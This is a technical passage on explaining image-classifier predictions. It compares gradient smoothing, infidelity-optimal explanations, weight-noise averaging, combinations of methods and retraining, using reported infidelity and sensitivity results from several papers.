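An explanation can pass all of these tests and still reveal little about the model. In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) ask what an explanation adds for someone who already knows the prediction. They start with every function the model could be, keep those that match the model's prediction at x, and then keep only those that also match its explanation there. The explanation is informative if the last step lowers the set's Rademacher complexity, which measures how well its functions can fit random labels at randomly drawn points.

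By this definition, the gradient is not informative if the model could be any differentiable function with outputs between −1 and 1. We can reshape the function that best fits the random labels in a tiny region around x so that its gradient at x matches the explanation. If the region contains none of the labelled points, the function still fits the labels equally well. Knowing the gradient at x therefore doesn't limit how well the model could fit random labels elsewhere.

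Günther and colleagues identify two ways around this. One is to know that the model is simple, with a bounded gradient that can't change too quickly. The other is to add a guarantee that the explanation is locally stable, meaning that it changes by at most δ times the distance between any two inputs within a radius r of x. With this guarantee, gradient explanations are informative for all differentiable functions with bounded gradients, a class for which the gradient alone is not enough.

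The guarantee is useful because it restricts the model. Smoothing makes explanations more stable, but a smoothed gradient can be stable even if the model is not, so the guarantee is not an argument for smoothing. If the model's gradient is never longer than G, Gaussian smoothing of width τ always gives a stable explanation with δ = 0.80 G/τ, so knowing that the explanation is this stable rules out no model that satisfies the bound.

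Günther and colleagues expect many of their negative results to carry over to gradients smoothed over small neighbourhoods. For the class of all differentiable functions with bounded outputs, the argument extends to neighbourhoods of any width. A function can fit the random labels with extremely narrow spikes that hardly affect its average gradient, and a small adjustment elsewhere can restore the required value. But if slopes are bounded, spikes can't be both tall and arbitrarily narrow. The average gradient over a region of fixed size then limits the values a function can take across that region, so the smoothed gradient can carry information that the gradient at a single point does not.

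The definition is strict because it allows the function to be chosen after the test points are known. Infidelity supports a weaker guarantee that holds for any model, however complex. If an explanation's infidelity is 0.01, its predicted fall in output is wrong by 0.3 or more for at most about 11% of test perturbations, because a larger share would push the mean squared error above 0.01. This guarantee applies only to perturbations drawn from the distribution used in the test, and only if the reader can trust whoever measured the infidelity. Günther and colleagues doubt that today's explanations of single predictions, without such additional information, would be appropriate under the EU's AI Act, which gives people a right to an explanation of some automated decisions.

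## Is it better to smooth the explanation, compute the optimum, or change the model?

Smoothing doesn't require retraining the model or deciding in advance which test the explanation should pass. Several alternatives require one of these. The tradeoffs below apply to the settings used in the experiments this section describes.

| Approach | What it needs | Cost of one explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth the gradient over nearby inputs | Gradients | 200 gradient calls |
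| Compute the infidelity-optimal explanation | Model outputs and a chosen test perturbation | 20,000 runs of the model |
| Average over noisy copies of the weights | Gradients and the weights themselves | About 10 gradient calls |
| Combine several explanation methods | Whatever the methods need, plus test perturbations | The cost of all the methods together |
| Retrain the model and use its gradient | Training data and control of the model | 1 gradient call, after retraining |

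### Computing the optimum

Since the infidelity-optimal explanation solves a regression, one can compute it directly instead of relying on an average to come close to it. Yeh and colleagues did this for their noisy-baseline test and for the removal of square patches. The table gives infidelity first and max-sensitivity second, and each row uses the smoothed explanation with the lowest infidelity.

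| Images and type of score | Best smoothed explanation | KernelSHAP | Optimum for the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, local | 1.52 / 0.22 | – | 0.51 / 0.35 |
| MNIST, global | 1.72 / 0.26 | 1.20 / 0.35 | 0.46 / 0.24 |
| CIFAR-10, global | 13.93 / 1.15 | 5.78 / 0.93 | 2.27 / 0.99 |
| ImageNet, global | 0.15 / 0.41 | – | 0.04 / 1.33 |

The optimum has the lowest infidelity by definition, so the size of the gap matters more than the ranking. The best smoothed explanation has three to six times the optimum's infidelity, which means smoothing leaves most of the avoidable error in place.

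KernelSHAP is a fairer comparison because it is optimal for a different test, one that removes scattered subsets of pixels. It still has much lower infidelity than any smoothed explanation on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. Fitting the model's outputs on altered images seems to predict the effect of removing parts of an image better than averaging gradients does, even when the alterations don't quite match those in the test.

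The optimum can also take less computation than a smoothed explanation. Yeh and colleagues estimated it from 20,000 perturbations per image, each of which takes one run of the model. A backward pass takes roughly twice as long as a forward one, so a gradient call is equivalent to about three runs. A smoothed gradient with 200 calls therefore takes about 600 runs, and the optimum takes some 33 times as many. But the best smoothed explanation on MNIST used integrated gradients, which at 50 steps per path take 10,000 gradient calls, or about 30,000 runs. The optimum takes fewer runs than that and has at most a third of the infidelity.

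The matrix inversion is a problem mainly for large images. With one score per pixel, a 224 × 224 image needs a matrix with 2.5 billion entries, which takes about 10 gigabytes at single precision. On ImageNet, Yeh and colleagues gave each 2 × 2 block of pixels a single score, which cuts the memory to a sixteenth. For patch removal, the matrix depends only on where the patches can fall, so one inversion works for every image of the same size. KernelSHAP produced only noise on ImageNet, even with the 2 × 2 blocks, so the table has no score for it there.

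The optimum's high sensitivity on ImageNet is harder to dismiss. A value of 1.33 means that a small change to the image turned the optimum by about 83°, more than it turned any other explanation in the comparison. One likely cause is that the patches are at least 10 pixels wide. A patch that removes one block also removes the block next to it at least 80% of the time, so the perturbations provide little information about how to divide the credit between them. Scores of (7, −6) and (−6, 7) for two neighbouring blocks predict the same fall whenever both disappear. Swapping one pair of scores for the other therefore barely changes infidelity, but the full change in the scores contributes to max-sensitivity. Sampling error would make this worse, since more than 12,000 scores have to be estimated from 20,000 perturbations.

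If this is the cause, smoothing the optimum should help, because averaging would cancel the arbitrary part of the scores while raising infidelity only a little. Yeh and colleagues smoothed only gradient-based explanations, so their results don't show whether smoothing the optimum helps.

The more basic limitation is that the optimum is fitted to one test. For the product x₁x₂ at (1, 1), the optimum under feature removal is (⅔, ⅔). Under faint Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1, its infidelity is 0.0023, 23 times the gradient's. Yeh and colleagues show that other standard methods are also optimal for particular tests. The gradient is the optimum for vanishingly small changes to one feature at a time, and occlusion scores, once divided by the feature values, are the optimum for removing one feature at a time. Choosing a method therefore in effect means choosing a test, and computing the optimum directly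 makes that choice explicit. Someone who can name the changes that matter, such as a lender who wants to know the effect of removing a debt, has little reason to smooth a gradient instead of computing the optimum.

### Averaging over weights

Bykov, Hedström and colleagues (2021), in *NoiseGrad*, proposed leaving the input alone and adding the noise to the network. Their starting point was an observation about SmoothGrad. At the recommended noise level of 10–20%, the noisy images often cross the decision boundary, and the network's accuracy drops noticeably. They conjectured that SmoothGrad works partly because it collects gradients from the steep region around that boundary. One can also bring the boundary to the input, by perturbing the weights:

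1. Multiply every weight by its own random factor, drawn from a Gaussian with mean 1.
2. Compute the explanation of the unaltered input using the perturbed network.
3. Repeat, and average the results. Bykov and colleagues found 10 repetitions sufficient.

The noise level is raised until the network has lost about 5% of its advantage over chance, so a ten-class network with 90% accuracy should fall to about 86%. FusionGrad perturbs both the weights and the input, each with half its usual noise.

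For the maximum of two features, averaging the gradient over copies of the model with noisy weights gives a result close to that of ordinary smoothing. With the function written as x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and 10% noise in the weights, the line where the gradient flips moves from copy to copy. At (1, 0.95), the average gradient is about (0.67, 0.38), compared with (0.62, 0.38) for a uniform kernel of radius 0.2. Infidelity under feature removal is 0.17 for the noisy-weight average, 0.151 for the kernel and 0.301 for the plain gradient.

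Bykov and colleagues tested the methods on MNIST digits pasted onto random CIFAR-10 photographs. They measured faithfulness as the correlation between predicted and actual changes in output, where higher is better.

| Explanation | Max-sensitivity | Faithfulness correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.076 | 0.341 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.059 | 0.347 |
| NoiseGrad | 0.022 | 0.364 |
| FusionGrad | 0.015 | 0.370 |

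FusionGrad cut sensitivity by 80% but improved faithfulness only slightly. With optimal scaling, infidelity depends on one minus the squared correlation, so FusionGrad's infidelity would be only about 2% below the gradient's. This estimate is rough because it treats an average correlation as if it came from a single image.

On ImageNet, Satkiewicz and colleagues found nearly the reverse: FusionGrad had lower infidelity but higher sensitivity than SmoothGrad. The two studies used different images, networks and noise settings, and it isn't clear which of these explains the different results. In both, FusionGrad was more faithful than SmoothGrad, but its effect on stability is unsettled.

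The clear advantage of NoiseGrad's weight noise is that the network never receives an invalid image. However, the average gradient over a few noisy networks is the gradient of their average output, so the scores explain that average instead of the network that made the prediction.

### Averaging over methods

Decker and colleagues take a weighted average of several explanations of the same input, choosing the weights to optimize a given measure. For infidelity, they record each method's prediction error on every test perturbation and, for each pair of methods, average the product of the two errors. The combined infidelity is a quadratic function of the weights, and a standard solver minimizes it over non-negative weights that add up to one. For example, if two methods have infidelities of 3 and 2 and the average product of their errors is 1, the best weights are ⅓ and ⅔. The combination then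 has an infidelity of 1.67, lower than either method alone.

This regression has one unknown per method, while the full optimum has one per feature. Decker and colleagues prove a bound on the loss from estimating the weights with m perturbations. The bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√m and grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of methods. At 95% confidence, going from 7 methods to 14 raises it by about 4%. The combination can't reach the full optimum unless that optimum is a weighted average of the methods' explanations, but it is much less likely to overfit.

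The same procedure can optimise for stability. Max-sensitivity isn't quadratic, so they instead minimised the average squared change of the explanation under small random shifts. On the image classifier ResNet18, max-sensitivity was 1.16 for the gradient, 0.90 for SmoothGrad, 0.64 for an equal-weight average of the methods and 0.51 for the optimised average. The optimised average was the most stable method they tried on all five networks.

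Weights chosen for faithfulness gave less stable explanations. On another network, MobileNetV2, the combination with the lowest infidelity had a max-sensitivity of 1.04, higher than the equal-weight average (0.72) and SmoothGrad (0.99). Optimising for stability alone is risky because if one of the candidates were a constant map, it would receive all the weight. Both goals are quadratic functions, so they can be added and optimised together, but someone still has to decide how much each one counts. The framework also keeps every score between 0 and 1, so a score cannot show that a feature lowers the output.

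### Averaging uphill

Satkiewicz and colleagues also tested a kind of average that needs much less computation. GradientAscent takes five steps of equal length from x, each in the direction of the current gradient, and uses the total displacement as the explanation. The displacement is a sum of five gradients scaled to equal length, so this method also averages gradients over other inputs, but it reaches those inputs by following the gradient instead of adding noise.

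Its infidelity was 29.5 on ResNet50, 18.5 on VGG11 and 4.5 on PVT, which is around half of SmoothGrad's or less on each network, and it took five gradient calls. Its max-sensitivity was between 1.22 and 1.27, higher than the plain gradient's, so lower infidelity doesn't require lower sensitivity. When they took the same five steps with SoftPullbacks, infidelity fell to 5.4, 5.6 and 1.6, the lowest of any method they tested, and sensitivity was below the plain gradient's on all three networks. These methods don't need retraining either, though SoftPullbacks require access to the network's layers. On this evidence, someone with full access to a convolutional network has better options than SmoothGrad.

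### Why a less curved model is easier to explain

The methods so far leave the model unchanged, but a gradient would need no correction if the model were nearly linear around x. Yeh and colleagues formalize this for a model whose gradient changes by at most L per unit of distance, so L limits the model's curvature.

The sensitivity limit follows at once, since moving the input by r changes the gradient by at most Lr. For infidelity, consider the path from x to x − I. The gradient at x predicts the fall in output exactly if the slope stays the same all the way. The slope can drift by at most L times the distance covered, and adding up this drift along the path gives an error of at most L‖I‖²/2. Squaring and averaging gives

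infidelity of the gradient ≤ (L²/4) E[‖I‖⁴].

Yeh and colleagues use ½ instead of ¼, which is also correct but looser. The product x₁x₂ has L = 1. Its max-sensitivity is r, which equals the first limit, and its infidelity under feature removal is ⅓, below the second limit of ½.

Lower curvature thus tightens both limits. However, the infidelity limit is of little use for large perturbations, because doubling the size of the perturbation raises the limit sixteenfold. Neither limit covers ReLU networks, because their gradients are discontinuous.

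For networks that use softplus instead, Yeh and colleagues give a sensitivity limit of r/4 times the product of the layers' squared weight norms. This limit is too low when the weights are small. With two layers of one unit each and weights of 1 and 0.5, it implies that the gradient changes by at most 0.0625 per unit of distance, but the actual rate at x = 0 is 0.088. A correct limit needs a separate term for each layer. It would still shrink with the weights, so their suggestion to penalise large weights during training still makes sense.

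### Adversarial training

Adversarial training is the main method Yeh and colleagues propose for reducing curvature. Each training step searches for the small change to the input that most increases the model's error, then trains the model on the altered input. They prove that the resulting loss is at most the ordinary loss plus a term for the size of the gradient and a term for the curvature, and conclude that adversarial training in effect penalises both.

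The inequality doesn't establish that. It shows that small gradients and low curvature are enough for a low adversarial loss. A model could in principle reach a low adversarial loss while the upper limit stays high, so whether training really flattens the model is a question for experiments. They compared two MNIST networks:

| Explanation (global) | Max-sensitivity, ordinary → adversarial | Infidelity, ordinary → adversarial |
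|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 2.32 → 0.21 | 2.42 → 0.36 |
| Smoothed gradient | 1.82 → 0.13 | 1.88 → 0.35 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.35 → 0.23 | 1.20 → 0.14 |
| Optimum for square patches | 0.24 → 0.11 | 0.46 → 0.06 |

The gradient's sensitivity fell by 91% and its infidelity by 85%. Smoothing reduced both far less on the ordinary network. On the adversarial one, it cut sensitivity by more than a third but lowered infidelity only from 0.36 to 0.35.

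Infidelity is in squared units of the model's output, and it fell by a similar proportion for every explanation in the table, including the optimum. The gradient had about five times the optimum's infidelity on the ordinary network and six times on the adversarial one, so it became no more faithful relative to the best available explanation. A network that was just as curved but gave outputs 39% as large would produce the same 85% fall. The model may really have become more linear, but we can't tell from these numbers whether it did or whether only the scale of its outputs changed. The networks also differed in more than their training, because Yeh and colleagues trained the ordinary one themselves and took the other from earlier work on robustness. The drop in sensitivity may partly reflect smaller gradients, since the ordinary gradient's sensitivity of 2.32 is too large to come from explanations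 of length 1.

### Two newer training methods

In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) measured how much an explanation changes relative to the change in the model's outputs, a ratio that should be low. For the plain gradient, adversarial training raised the ratio from 11.0 to 13.1 on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, and also raised it on CIFAR-10 and on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Part of the increase may be arithmetic, because the ratio divides by the change in outputs, which is smaller for a robust model.

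Their remedy is to smooth inside the network. After the first block of layers, they blur each feature map (the grid of values that one filter produces) with a Gaussian, mix the blurred maps using learned weights, and add the result to the originals. They then train the whole network adversarially. This brought the ratio on Fashion-MNIST down to 11.8. The method improved on adversarial training alone in all six comparisons (the gradient and integrated gradients on three datasets), but never matched the ordinary network. Explanations became more stable under random noise, but a test that removes the top-ranked pixels showed no consistent change in faithfulness. The paper doesn't report infidelity or max-sensitivity.

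Changing the model this way lowered its accuracy from 90.9% to 80.8% on CIFAR-10 and from 96.3% to 66.6% on Imagenette. Adversarial training caused most of the loss on Imagenette and all of it on CIFAR-10, where blurring slightly raised accuracy.

Bhusal and colleagues also asked 65 graduate students to rate gradient maps from the three kinds of model on a five-point scale. Agreement that the map gave enough information averaged 2.08 for ordinary models, 2.99 for adversarial ones and 3.33 for adversarial ones with blurring. Agreement with "I trust the model's classification" averaged 2.02, 3.08 and 3.14. Participants could not check whether a map was right, and they expressed more trust in models that are wrong about 20% of the time than in models wrong about 10% of the time. The ratings are therefore better evidence that the maps look convincing than that they help people judge a model.

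An approach that needs less computation changes only the learning rate, which sets the size of training steps. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026) start from earlier findings that large steps steer training away from regions where the loss curves sharply with respect to the weights. But explanations depend on curvature with respect to the input. They prove that flatness with respect to the weights carries over to the input under several assumptions, including that training has nearly converged and that a certain ratio of signal to gradient size across the layers doesn't fall as the learning rate rises.

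The stability test was a deliberate search for harmful shifts, which is stricter than random sampling. The score is the change in the explanation's direction, minus a penalty if the model's output changes too.

| Training of ResNet50 on Imagenette | Accuracy | Change in explanation under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77% | 0.61 |
| Large learning rate | 83% | 0.10 |
| Explicit penalty on the input gradient | 84% | 0.11 |
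| Adversarial training | 78% | 0.21 |
| Ordinary, with softplus replacing ReLU afterwards | 10% | 0.00 |

The large learning rate did about as well as the explicit penalty, which made training about four times slower. Ignoring the output penalty, the scores of 0.61 and 0.10 correspond to turns of about 36° and 6°. The 10% accuracy in the last row is chance for ten classes, so stability alone proves little. On a vision transformer the improvement was smaller, from 0.11 to 0.07, and it often didn't carry over to explanations based on attention weights. Mehrpanah and colleagues attribute this to the requirement that these weights add up to one.

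Accuracy rose by six points, which suggests the ordinary network's learning rate was too low. Practitioners who tune the learning rate for accuracy may already have some of this benefit. The paper gives no infidelity scores, and all its networks were trained from scratch on fairly small datasets.

### Which model needs explaining?

Retraining, unlike smoothing, doesn't help auditors or anyone investigating a past decision, because they have to work with the model as it was. If a bank's model refused someone a loan last month, a flatter model trained this month can't explain that refusal, however stable its gradients are. The new model may rely on other features and, judging by the accuracy figures above, may often make different predictions. Retraining is an option for a developer who has not yet deployed the model and is free to give explanations some weight in its design.

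Yeh and colleagues mention a middle option, which is to keep the trained network but average its outputs over noisy copies of each input at prediction time. SmoothGrad is then the gradient of the deployed system, up to sampling error, so the objection that it describes some other function no longer applies. Each prediction requires one run of the network per noisy copy, and the averaged system may be less accurate than the original.
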